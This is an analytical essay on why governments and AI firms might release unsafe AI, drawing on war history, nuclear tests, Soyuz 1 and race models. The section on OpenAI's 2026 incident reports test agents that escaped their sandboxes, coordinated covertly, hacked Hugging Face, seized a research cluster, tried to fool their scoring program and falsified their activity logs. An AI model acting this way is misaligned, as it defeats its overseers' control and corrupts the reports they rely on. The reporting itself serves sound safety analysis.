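The most likely case of a hurried release comes from a company, OpenAI. On 27 January its head, Sam Altman, said that it would bring some releases forward. It launched a new model, o3-mini, four days later, but Altman had already said on 17 January that the model would come out within a couple of weeks. DeepSeek also put pressure on OpenAI to publish model weights, which it had not done for a language model since 2019. OpenAI published weights that August, after Altman had delayed the release in July for more safety tests.

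## Arrogance: too much confidence in control and in the lead

OpenAI's extra tests in July 2025 made sense only if the company might have missed something. Developers who are sure of their system have no reason to delay it, so arrogance can lead to a dangerous release without panic, even when no rival is close. Developers may be too sure that the system is safe, that people could correct it after release, or that their lead over a rival will last.

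A government will put p, the danger it sees in its own release, lower if it is confident that the system is safe or that people could correct it. Suppose officials expect a 40 percent chance that the system will do something seriously harmful, and a 75 percent chance that people would then stop it in time. They would put p at 10 percent. If the chance of stopping it is really 50 percent, the true danger is 20 percent, so the officials see only half of it even though they judged the system itself correctly.

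### Telling arrogance from error

Suppose three governments each release a system with a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster. Officials in the first were arrogant, because their test results indicated 20 percent and they persuaded themselves that the risk was 10. Officials in the second made an honest error, because their results indicated 10 percent and nobody could reasonably have known better. The third government estimated the risk at 20 percent and knowingly accepted it because it thought waiting was worse.

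In *Fortune Favours the Bold*, Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman (2011) similarly distinguish overconfident states, which attack because they believe they will win, from risk-taking states, which attack even though they know they will probably lose.

Some people in AI state their gamble openly. Häggström describes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's idea of a "Faust parameter", the highest chance of human extinction that a person would accept from AI. Aaronson's own is 2 percent, because he thinks AI might save humanity from other dangers. That may be a bad bet, but it isn't arrogance, because Aaronson states the risk and others can argue with it. Häggström adds that nobody should apply such a figure to each release separately. If every release carried a 2 percent chance of extinction, humanity would have less than an even chance of surviving 35 of them.

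The outcome alone can't show which kind of decision a government made. Officials who correctly put the danger at 10 percent and go ahead will still cause a disaster one time in ten. A historian has to find out what evidence they had, whether anyone looked for more, and what happened to people who brought bad news.

### Overconfidence and war

The best-known research on overconfident governments concerns war. *Overconfidence and War* (2004), by the political scientist Dominic Johnson, argues that states are no more rational than people, who tend to exaggerate their virtue, their control over events and their prospects. The book compares two crises that led to war, in 1914 and in Vietnam, with two that didn't, Munich in 1938 and Cuba in 1962. Including crises that ended peacefully partly answers the objection that Achen and Snidal raised against earlier case studies, though four cases are very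 few.

Johnson and colleagues cite counts in which states that started wars lost between a quarter and a half of them since 1500, and most of them since 1945. These counts are weaker evidence of overconfidence than they look, since a government may start a war at poor odds because it expects worse odds later, as Moltke did in 1914. In experimental war games, overconfident players were more likely to attack without provocation.

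In *The War Puzzle Revisited*, Johnson (2023) explains that a state can be both frightened and overconfident because people tend to exaggerate threats from others and overrate themselves. Johnson thinks Russia did both in 2022, when it exaggerated the danger from NATO and expected to take Kyiv quickly, and predicts that the United States and China will make the same mistakes about each other.

The two mistakes together can be worse than either alone. For example, a government might have a system with a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster and a rival with a 10 percent chance of releasing first. With the values from the first example of the threshold model (r = 0.2 and v = 0.5), its threshold is 6 percent, so it should wait. If fear makes it estimate the rival's chance at 30 percent, the threshold rises to 18 percent and it still waits. If overconfidence makes it estimate its own danger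 at 15 percent, it also waits. If it makes both mistakes, it releases, because its estimate of 15 percent is below the 18 percent threshold.

Johnson and colleagues tried to explain why overconfidence survives despite the harm it does. They simulated about fifty states on a map, each of which believed its strength was some multiple of the real figure. States attacked neighbors they expected to beat. The overconfident ones fought extra wars against stronger opponents, and many of them died out. But a few won several wars in a row, grew large and absorbed the rest, so the surviving states were usually overconfident. Moderate overconfidence did better than extreme overconfidence. When states could attack at worse than even odds, underconfident states did best.

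The simulation is a warning about learning from winners, in technology as well as war. Today's leading AI companies may be the lucky ones among many that took too much risk. In the simulation, an unlucky state destroys only itself, whereas losing control of an AI could destroy the careful states too.

Critics doubt that optimism before a war is usually a bias. Fearon argued in 1995 that two rational governments can disagree about who would win, because each has secret information and a reason to bluff. The psychologist Don Moore and the economist Paul Healy showed in *The Trouble with Overconfidence* (2008) that researchers had been using "overconfidence" to mean several different things. The most consistent mistake was being too sure that an estimate was exact. On hard tasks, people also tend to overestimate how well they did but think that others did better. If this pattern applies to AI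 developers, they could overrate their control while underrating their lead.

Overconfidence can also seem to explain any result. *Leveraging evolved instincts* (Blumstein, 2021), a review of a later book by Johnson, describes George Washington as overconfident to the point of arrogance, but it also describes the British, who lost to him, as overconfident. Johnson answers that British leaders dismissed the Americans and failed to finish them off when they could. That may be right, but it is much easier to see after the war than before it.

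### How rivalry makes it worse

A government in a race wants people who promise results, which can make it overconfident even if every adviser is honest. Suppose ten teams estimate the danger of the same system. The true figure is 20 percent, and their estimates typically miss by 5 percentage points in either direction. The lowest of the ten estimates will be about 12 percent on average. A leader who puts the most optimistic team in charge will therefore underestimate the danger, even though none of the teams is arrogant. The same thing happens when any of ten developers can release a system without the others' consent, because the most optimistic one releases first. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse in 2016.

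Rivalry also makes doubt look disloyal. In 1949 a committee under Robert Oppenheimer, who had run Los Alamos during the war, advised against a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb. In December 1953 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which was responsible for American nuclear weapons, listed his opposition among its charges that he was a security risk. It withdrew his clearance the following June. The AEC based its final decision on other grounds, mainly his character and associations, but other scientists almost certainly still saw the case as a warning.

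It is harder to show that AI companies punish doubters. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI's head of ethics and several senior safety staff had recently left. People leave companies for many reasons, so these departures alone don't show that OpenAI was punishing doubters.

Secrecy makes overconfidence harder to correct, because outsiders can't find mistakes in work they can't see. In September 2026, the White House asked American companies, for security reasons, to keep new models from British testers. The request also removed people who might have found a fault.

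### Castle Bravo

Castle Bravo, the most destructive American nuclear test, shows several of these problems at once. On 1 March 1954 the United States set off a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. The designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons, but the actual yield was 15.

The bomb's fuel contained two forms of lithium. The designers expected lithium-6 to produce tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily, and lithium-7 to do almost nothing. But fast neutrons also broke up the lithium-7, which made much more tritium. According to Richard Rhodes's history *Dark Sun* (1995), the Los Alamos group that measured how lithium behaves had used a technique that missed this reaction.

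The wind carried fallout east over inhabited islands. It exposed about 240 Marshall Islanders, 28 American servicemen and the 23 crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon No. 5*. On Rongelap, roughly 100 miles away, children played in the white ash. People there vomited, lost hair and suffered skin burns. The Americans took about two days to evacuate them, and many of the children later developed thyroid tumors. The fishing boat's radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September.

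The mistake about lithium seems to have been honest, though a laboratory that knew how little anyone had tested the fuel might have allowed for a wider range of results. A month later another bomb in the same series, Castle Koon, produced about a tenth of the expected yield. So the designers were too sure of their numbers, rather than simply too hopeful or too fearful about their bombs. Moore and Healy found this kind of mistake most often.

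The decision to leave people on Rongelap looks much more like arrogance. The United States had moved them away in 1946 before far smaller tests at Bikini, but in 1954 it left them in place, even though the forecast the night before the test showed the winds becoming less favorable. The islanders' safety depended on both the yield and the wind being close to what was predicted, and the commanders had no good reason to be so sure of either.

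The Americans were in a hurry because of their rivalry with the Soviet Union, which had tested a bomb containing fusion fuel in August 1953. But moving a few hundred people would have taken little time. A more modest commander would probably have evacuated the islands and still held the test, so arrogance explains the harm to the islanders much better than it explains the decision to hold the test.

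Secrecy then delayed the correction, because the American government wouldn't publish what the fallout contained. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had left Los Alamos in 1944, concluded from Japanese measurements that most of the bomb's energy came from fission, which meant it produced far more radioactive fallout than officials had let the public believe.

### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

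The same community of physicists had been more careful about a worse danger. In the summer of 1942 Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might heat the air so much that nitrogen nuclei would fuse, releasing enough heat to spread the reaction around the world. Hans Bethe calculated that this could not happen, because the hot air would lose energy as radiation faster than the reactions could supply it. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller later repeated the analysis using assumptions that deliberately favored ignition, and still found that the energy lost would exceed the energy produced.

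Häggström treats the first nuclear explosion, the Trinity test of July 1945, as a precedent for companies that release AI despite doubts. The physicists' report that called further work "highly desirable" is dated August 1946, more than a year after the test, so those who held the test could not have ignored its advice. The report does suggest that some uncertainty remained, since people who were completely certain in 1945 would hardly have asked for more work a year later.

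Historians also disagree about how much risk the scientists were willing to accept. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Arthur Compton, the head of the project's Chicago laboratory. Buck reported that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Bethe rejected this story in 1976, insisting that the calculations had shown ignition was impossible. Compton never publicly corrected Buck, but he had written in a 1956 memoir that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity.

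Bethe's account fits the surviving calculations better. They compare energy gained with energy lost, and it is hard to see how anyone could have derived odds of three in a million from them. But the word "impossible" does not allow for a mistake in the calculation. Toby Ord points out in *The Precipice* (2020) that American physicists were right about the atmosphere but wrong about the lithium.

These cases differ in whether anyone looked for the worst outcome beforehand. The physicists identified it three years before the test, tried to prove themselves wrong and found a reason in basic physics why it wouldn't happen. AI developers have no comparable theory. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 concluded that the model was "probably" not yet able to copy itself and gather resources on its own, and that more research was needed. Häggström finds the wording eerily similar to the physicists'.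 The evidence for OpenAI's conclusion was much weaker, because testers can only report what they saw a model do.

### What happened at OpenAI in 2026

The clearest evidence about how well developers control their systems is an accident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their isolated test environments and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An agent is a copy of a model that works through a task on its own. The main model involved was a research model that OpenAI never planned to release.

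METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, investigated with Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents that should have been working separately had worked out how to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to fool the program that scored them. They also studied how to falsify the records of their actions. About 7 percent of the records METR examined contained successful falsifications, all small.

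OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) shows how the company missed the danger. One of its teams had noticed unauthorized communication and internet access in late May. When the agents' activity caused an outage in early July, the leaders who handled it didn't understand the significance of what the team had seen. They fixed the problems they knew about and restarted the tests. The agents broke into Hugging Face within days, but OpenAI's security system didn't raise the alarm until 19 July. By then, agents had also gained control of one of the company's own research clusters.

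OpenAI's staff had tested the barriers around the agents and concentrated their monitoring on the work they considered riskiest, which didn't include these tests. Calling them arrogant would therefore be too simple. But by the end of May the company had evidence that its barriers were failing, and it went on acting as if they held. An organization can be overconfident even if nobody in it is, when the people with the evidence aren't the ones making the decision. A government with several ministries and intelligence agencies could easily have the same problem.

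METR's account is limited because its investigators had six days at OpenAI and the company could remove confidential information from their report. METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, apart from what the report notes.

Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a December report from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), found that many of the properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) says that developers cannot yet guarantee that their systems will behave as intended. AISI had an incident during its own tests, which suggests that expertise in AI safety does not protect an organisation from incidents.

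### The case that control has worked well enough

Developers can reply that their safeguards worked whenever they used them. In that kind of test, OpenAI found that its models were over 100 times less likely to attack computer infrastructure when it added the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT. It also says that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. In May, two months before the incident, AISI judged that existing oversight methods largely worked well. The institute's first report on AI trends also found safeguards improving, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*.

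This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks control is hopeless, but it is less reassuring about arrogance, because OpenAI had effective monitors and didn't think it needed them for these tests. OpenAI also made its estimate after it knew what to look for.

No AI release has yet caused a society-wide disaster, which is another argument for confidence, but this record is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If each release had a 5 percent chance of causing such a disaster, there would still be a 21 percent chance of getting through 30 releases without one. The systems released so far are also weaker than the next ones will be. Rendall and colleagues think decades without a nuclear war have made governments complacent, and they worry that apparent success with AI could do the same.

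A stronger argument is that release teaches developers things no test can. Under what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, the company watches how its systems behave in real use and keeps improving the safeguards. Millions of users will try things that no tester would think of, and it is better to learn from small failures while models are still weak. But this works only if the failures stay small and the developer can correct them. There might be no second chance with an advanced AI that resisted correction, so the argument supports releasing today's models much more strongly than it supports the release in the opening case.

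### Winning a lead and spending it on safety

Some people accept all these dangers and still want to race. They argue that the more careful side should get well ahead and then use the extra time to make its system safe. Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of a year or two would leave a margin for safety that a lead of a month or two would not.

The size of the lead matters. If safety research works as fast as Gan assumes, a leader with a 20 percent chance of disaster could reduce it to about 9 percent by spending a nine-month lead on safety, but only to about 17 percent with a two-month lead. If safety research is slower, even nine months might not reduce the risk much.

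The leader must also know how far ahead it is, and the lead must last through the pause. The United States misjudged its lead after 1945, when it was the only country with atomic bombs. General Groves thought the Soviet Union might need up to 20 years to build one. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw wartime science, had warned in 1944 that a capable country could catch up in three or four. The Soviets took four years, with help from spies at Los Alamos. In September 1949, three weeks after the first Soviet test, a CIA memorandum still gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for it.

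Finally, the leader has to stop when its system is most valuable and its rivals are trying hardest to catch up. A government or company that got ahead by moving fast may have few people left who want to slow down. The race for the lead may also have made its rivals more reckless, as it can in Stafford and colleagues' model.

No state has clearly carried out this plan. During its atomic monopoly, the United States proposed international control of atomic energy but kept building and testing bombs. The restrictions that the US government placed on the best American models in June 2026 come closer, since American companies were probably ahead of Chinese ones. But the restrictions limited who could use the models and didn't stop companies from developing stronger ones.

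The best example from a company is OpenAI, which slowed work on its Astra model in August 2026 because of what the model might do in cyberattacks. Axios suggested in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that this could be the first time a leading developer had slowed work for this reason. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training for its latest models and an open-ended hold on its largest planned training run of that kind. The company estimated that its new monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors.

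That was a real sacrifice, but it is weak support for the plan. OpenAI wasn't clearly ahead, since Anthropic had models of similar strength. OpenAI also slowed down after an accident, rather than because it had time to spare. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the pause a positive sign and said the aim should be enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, not a fixed delay. By November OpenAI had released Astra.

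Anthropic once committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their abilities outran its ability to control them. It weakened that commitment in February 2026, arguing that a developer who paused alone might let less careful ones take the lead. Martin explains in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that the heads of the leading American AI companies all called for a slower pace in September, but none wanted to slow down alone.

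## Greed: the prize and those who profit from the race

A company that slowed down alone might let less careful rivals take the lead, and it would also lose customers to them. Worry about safety and love of profit can therefore both lead a company to keep racing, and nobody can tell from its behavior which matters more to it. Governments' motives are just as hard to judge. Two countries may both hurry to build advanced AI first, one so that nobody can threaten it and the other out of greed, so that it can dominate its neighbors.

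### Security-seeking and greedy states

The political scientist Charles Glaser argues in *Rational Theory of International Politics* (2010) that a state's best strategy depends on its motives, its military capabilities and what it knows about its rival's motives. According to a summary from George Washington University, the theory distinguishes states that want only security from "greedy" states that want to change the existing order.

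Greedy and insecure rivals call for different policies. Glaser (2024) writes in *Fear Factor* that the standard response to a greedy state is to deter it by building up military strength and showing resolve. If the rival is merely insecure, the same measures can frighten it into arming further, a problem known as the security dilemma.

An analyst who sees a rival racing for advanced AI learns very little about whether it is greedy or seeking security. Suppose the analyst starts out thinking that the two are equally likely. A greedy state would certainly race, while a security-seeking one that believed AI would bring a decisive advantage would race nine times out of ten. Seeing the rival race should then raise the probability that it is greedy only from 50 to 53 percent.

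Public statements by American leaders can also alarm rivals. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has proposed that democracies use AI to gain "robust military superiority" and bring about an "eternal 1991". He means this as a way to protect democracy, but 1991 was the year the Soviet Union collapsed, and an official in Beijing could easily read the phrase as a plan for domination. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) cites it as a clear reason for China and Russia to worry about their security. Trump's talk of winning AI can be read the same way.

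A better test is to offer the rival a deal that would leave both countries safe and neither dominant. A greedy state would want to refuse, even if it would be willing to wait for more safety tests when nobody else was close. But a security-seeking state might also refuse because it didn't trust the other side to keep its word.

The political scientist John Mearsheimer objects that Glaser's theory is normative, meaning it tells states what they should do rather than explaining what they do. That limits the theory's use here, because the claim about panic, arrogance and greed is about why governments act as they do.

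### How the first superintelligence might win everything

Even a state that wants only security may take great risks if it believes the winner will be able to dominate everyone else. Bostrom set out the best-known case for this belief in *Superintelligence* (2014), and Aschenbrenner applied it to the United States and China ten years later. It has roughly four steps:

1. Recursive self-improvement begins, and each generation of AI arrives sooner than the last.
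2. A short lead in time then becomes a large lead in ability. If AI's abilities double every year, a country six months ahead has systems 1.4 times as capable as its rival's. If they double every month, its systems are 64 times as capable.
3. The leader turns this into military superiority, including a way around its rivals' nuclear weapons.
4. It does all this before the rivals can copy the AI, steal it or attack.

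Aschenbrenner illustrates the third step with the Gulf War of 1991, in which an American-led coalition destroyed much of Iraq's army and lost only a few hundred soldiers. He puts the coalition's technological lead at 20 or 30 years and expects superintelligence to produce that much progress in a few years.

The case for racing also assumes that a country's security depends on who wins, and that somebody else is racing or soon will be, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out in *Against racing to AGI*. The leading country must also keep control of its AI, or the AI, rather than any country, will have the decisive advantage.

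### Doubts about the prize

In a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Fearon argues against the third step. North Korea has about 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite safe from invasion. Fearon compares great-power conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, in which size and strength matter most. Nuclear weapons made it more like an auction, which a weaker country can win if it cares more and is willing to run a higher risk of nuclear war.

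A country with superintelligence could escape this only by destroying all of its rival's nuclear weapons at once or by stopping every one of them on the way. Destroying them would require finding submarines, mobile launchers and hidden warheads at the same moment, in an operation with thousands of steps that nobody could rehearse. AI might improve each step, but leaders still couldn't know whether the whole operation would work. The rival could get around even a perfect missile shield by smuggling bombs in by sea or along drug routes. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because of American missile defenses.

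Fearon makes an exception for an AI that could control the minds of a rival's leaders, but thinks such an AI is unlikely. He also doubts that anyone can usefully define superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine. They suggest that people guessing whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas guessing how humans might defeat them. Fearon's argument therefore seems much stronger if AI is somewhat better than people than if it is far better. It also doesn't apply to countries without nuclear weapons or a nuclear ally.

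Theft and imitation threaten the fourth step. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a five-level security scale for AI developers, on which only the highest level would keep out the best-equipped state spies. In 2025, observers generally put the companies at level two or three. Competitors can also catch up through distillation. Abiri (2025) notes in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from nine to two percent in thirteen months. Those figures come from a public leaderboard where people vote for the answer they prefer, so they are weak evidence of who is ahead in AI research or cyberattacks.

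A stolen model also needs chips to run on. If China had a fifth of America's computing power, it could run only about a fifth as many copies. Theft would greatly shrink the American lead but not remove it.

The last doubt is about how quickly AI would make a country more powerful. A country with a brilliant design for a drone swarm still needs factories and trained crews, and has to make thousands of small decisions on which people disagree. Scharre, writing for the think tank CNAS (2021), expects countries to gain power by adopting AI widely. Britain and Germany gained power by industrializing early, but that took decades. If AI spreads as slowly, being a few months late to invent it would matter little. People who expect AI to improve itself rapidly answer that it will also design and run the factories, though building them would still take time.

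Even with these doubts, the prize still affects a government's calculations. If officials give each of the four steps a 70 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, the chance of a decisive advantage is 24 percent. Suppose also that coming second is worth nothing if the winner has a decisive advantage and 0.9 if it doesn't. With the other values from the threshold model's first example, the government would accept up to a 23 percent chance of disaster. That limit would be 14 percent if it thought a decisive advantage was impossible and 50 percent if it thought one was certain.

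### Whether racing defeats itself

Katzke and Futerman accept the prize for the sake of argument and try to show that it makes racing foolish. If superintelligence would let the United States dominate China, China has a strong reason to attack American data centers and chip factories before the system is ready. The United States could avoid this danger in three ways, and each of them undermines the case for racing:

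- China might not realize what superintelligence could do. But then it isn't racing, and the United States has no need to.
- The project might stay secret. But its power use, buildings and supply chains would be very hard to hide.
- China might expect to win the race itself. But that requires such a close race that neither side has time to spare for safety.

The American lead disappears if Chinese spies can steal the system, but China has more reason to attack if they can't.

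Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that a rival would start such a war. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it exists, an attack might fail to stop the program, and both countries have nuclear weapons. But the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962, and Rendall and colleagues think a rival might do the same if it could see the other side's AI rapidly improving itself.

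The prize also makes losing control of the AI more dangerous. Any system that could defeat every army would be a catastrophe if it stopped obeying. It would probably also be harder to control, because it could give one country a decisive lead only by improving very fast, leaving little time to develop new safeguards. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that if racing doubles the pace of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models.

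The few people in charge of such a system would also have a decisive advantage over their own country. Katzke and Futerman warn that an American victory could end American democracy, which many supporters of the race want to protect. Citizens should therefore value victory less than their leaders might. A greedy leader could see this power at home as part of the prize.

A larger prize seems to bring larger dangers, but it also makes losing worse, so it doesn't necessarily give a government reason to stop racing. In the earlier example, the danger above which a government acting alone should prefer to wait rises from 14 percent to 50 percent as the prize grows from nothing to complete domination.

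In Katzke and Futerman's example, the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States does not. It considers Chinese domination as bad as loss of control, so v, the value of coming second, is zero. The threshold is then 20 percent, and the United States builds because its 10 percent risk of losing control is lower.

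They reply that the two countries can still avoid the race, because each would rather hold back if it expected the other to. In their example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, the countries need very little trust, because each should hold back if it sees more than an 11 percent chance that the other will too.

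But this reply depends on the assumption that states care mainly about survival. If a country also wanted to dominate others, it would value racing alone at more than 2. At a value of 9, it would hold back only if it thought its rival was more likely than not to do the same. At any value above 10, it would race even if it were certain that its rival wouldn't. Greed can therefore make a race inevitable where two frightened states could have avoided it.

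Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a similar conclusion about racing, but their payoffs favor restraint less. After they reduce the benefits of racing to reflect the dangers and doubts, a country gets 3 if both hold back or if it races alone, 1 if both race, and 0 if it holds back while its rival races. They conclude that racing no longer dominates. But with these payoffs, racing is never worse than holding back, and it is better if there is any chance that the rival will race.

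They ask readers to consider only how the outcomes rank, which leaves out the possibility that extinction is much worse than domination. That possibility would favor restraint. Their stronger point is that a country's choice affects its rival's. They take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race whatever happens, because they find such certainty unrealistic.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, including Dung, 2026) tests the question in a more detailed model. Two states each choose to pause or race, and racing carries a 15 percent chance of catastrophe. Both pause if the harm from a catastrophe is large enough relative to the benefit of winning, and both race if it is small enough. In between, either each state pauses only if it trusts the other to, or the leader pauses while the laggard races to overtake it.

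When Roussel and colleagues made the winner's advantage smaller in their model, a less severe catastrophe was enough to make pausing rational, which counts against the idea that a big prize discourages racing. Pausing was also rational more often when the states were unsure whether anyone could build superintelligence. A government has good reason to pause if it thinks losing control would be far worse than losing to a rival, but may reasonably race if it thinks the two are equally bad, even though both countries would be better off if neither raced.

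### Companies and investors

Some people gain from a race whoever wins it. *When the Chips Are Down* (April 2026), by Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors, examines how technology companies use the idea of a race with China. One of the four describes much of the research in a Transformer article, *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

Technology executives were warning about Chinese competition before ChatGPT was released. In 2017 Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun a "Manhattan Project" for artificial general intelligence and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was only a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, warned the Senate that restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead.

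Others have since used the race to seek contracts and oppose regulation. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then the head of Scale AI, which sells data and AI services to the Pentagon, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling President Trump that America must win the "AI War". The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website opposing SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models, on the grounds that it would let China take the lead. In March 2025 OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice on Trump's AI Action Plan, including as a reason to loosen copyright rules on training data. Aschenbrenner, after predicting a race that would require enormous spending on computing power, started a hedge fund that invests in chips, energy and data centers and reportedly manages over $1.5 billion.

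The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls this mix of economic and security goals "a critical asset for US AI firms". Abiri, a law professor, calls the resulting policy the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that it makes sense only if a lead lasts, rules slow developers a lot, and the speed gained is worth more to national security than the safety lost. Abiri rejects all three assumptions, partly because emissions rules didn't destroy the car industry and, in Abiri's view, created Tesla and BYD. That example is fairly weak for AI, since a carmaker can make up a year lost to regulation, while a country that expects the leader in AI to gain a decisive advantage fears that it can't.

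The companies say their warnings about China are sincere. Marc Andreessen, a founder of Andreessen Horowitz, has written that the greatest risk of AI is that China wins global dominance. OpenAI says AI built on democratic principles must prevail over autocratic AI. It opposed SB 1047 partly by arguing that the federal government, not individual states, should regulate AI's risks to national security. The American Edge Project, a lobbying group that Meta funds, objects that a patchwork of state laws would slow American companies and help China. Anthropic, however, told California's governor that the amended SB 1047's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

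Transformer accepts that some advocates are sincere and have legitimate concerns. It also discloses that its main funder has close links with Anthropic and gave money to think tanks that shaped the Biden administration's chip controls. The research establishes that companies use the China argument and gain from it, but it can't show that they would stop using it if the profit disappeared.

The argument's effect on government decisions is also hard to judge. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, but his main objection was that it covered only the largest and most expensive models. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted for a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, and supporters warned that America would lose to China without it. The Senate then removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. The argument seems to have had more effect on Trump, who in May 2026 shelved his first order on reviewing models.

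Companies can also influence a release through what they tell officials, because governments learn much of what they know about AI from the companies that build it. If a company exaggerates a rival's progress to win a contract, an honest official may overestimate q, the chance that the rival will go first. The government would then look panicked, even though the company's greed caused the mistake.

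### When profit favors the rival

Greed doesn't always make a race worse. Nvidia, which wants to sell chips to China, opposes tighter export controls. So does the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group whose members include Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. Anthropic supports tighter controls. It sells no chips, and its models compete with Chinese ones.

The American government has shared in the profits. It let Nvidia resume selling its H20 chip to China in 2025, which angered many of Washington's security experts, according to Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025). Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of the revenue. When Trump allowed sales of the stronger H200 that December, he announced that the government would take 25 percent.

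These deals brought China closer to the United States, which should raise q. But they may also have made China less desperate, and a Chinese company that can buy American chips has less need to steal them. The motive was at least partly money, and the deals could either raise or lower the danger of a hasty release.

### Soyuz 1 and prestige

Leaders may also want to be first for the glory. On 23 April 1967 the Soviet Union launched Vladimir Komarov on Soyuz 1, the first crewed flight of its new spacecraft. Mission planners meant to launch a second ship the next day, dock the two, and have two of the second ship's crew spacewalk to Komarov's. But one of Soyuz 1's solar panels failed to open, leaving it short of power, and its orientation was hard to control. Controllers canceled the second launch and brought Komarov home early. The main parachute stuck in its container, the reserve parachute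 tangled, and Komarov died when the capsule hit the ground.

The engineers had good reason to expect trouble, because none of their three attempts to fly the ship without a crew had fully succeeded. In November 1966 the first ship lost control of its orientation and blew itself up during its return. The second never left the launch pad, where its escape rocket fired unexpectedly and started a fire that killed at least one person. The third came down on the frozen Aral Sea in February 1967 with a hole burned through its heat shield.

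Soviet leaders badly wanted a success. They hadn't put anyone in space for two years, while the United States had flown ten crewed Gemini missions. May Day was a week away, and the revolution's fiftieth anniversary was that year. But historians disagree about how directly anyone pressed the engineers to launch, and about the popular claim that Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, insisted on the date.

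The most dramatic account comes from *Starman* (1998), a biography of the first person in space, Yuri Gagarin. In that version, inspectors listed 203 faults, Gagarin helped send a warning to the leadership, and officials suppressed it and punished those who passed it on. Komarov supposedly expected to die but flew anyway, because Gagarin was his backup and would have been sent instead. The story relies heavily on a former KGB officer who told it decades later. No copy of the warning has surfaced, and space historians doubt much of the account.

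The diary of General Nikolai Kamanin, who oversaw the cosmonauts' training, is better evidence because he wrote it at the time. Shortly before the launch, he was not fully confident that the mission would succeed, but saw no strong enough reason to object. He seems to have gone along with a plan he doubted, without believing that it meant certain death for a friend.

Prestige explains the timing better than fear of the Americans does. In January a fire had killed three astronauts during a ground test of Apollo 1, and the United States had stopped crewed flights while it investigated. By April, the Soviet Union had more time than it had seemed to have at New Year. The engineers also made an honest mistake. Boris Chertok, one of the program's senior engineers, later wrote that workers had probably left a sticky residue inside the parachute container during manufacturing. Nobody seems to have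 known about it. Another flight without a crew might have revealed the problem, but the wish for an early triumph made such a flight less likely.

Prestige doesn't fit any of the three words well. Panic is a fear and arrogance is a mistaken belief, but a leader can want glory while judging both the rival and the spacecraft correctly. Greed comes closest, because prestige also lowers v. If the world remembers only who was first, coming second is worth much less. But greed here means wanting power or profit, and a government may want admiration for its own sake. It may also want prestige for security, as when Khrushchev used Soviet successes in space to make his missile force look stronger than it was.

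A government that wants prestige also behaves somewhat differently from a greedy one. It cares about anniversaries, which matter little to a government that wants power or money. It also has more reason to be careful, since a public disaster would destroy the admiration it wants. This motive is closer to honor, which the Athenian envoys named alongside fear and interest, than to greed.

The same motive may influence AI. Graham Webster, a China scholar at Stanford, told Transformer that Americans treat artificial general intelligence as a "heroic narrative" in which one laboratory leads humanity into a new era. He sees little of this in China, although some Chinese cities that rushed to adopt DeepSeek's model in 2025 seem to have done so partly out of pride.

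## Release decided calmly, and whether "usually" holds

A government free of panic, arrogance, greed and concern for prestige could still release an unsafe system. In the threshold model, the calm government does so without making any mistake, and better leaders with the same values would also release it.

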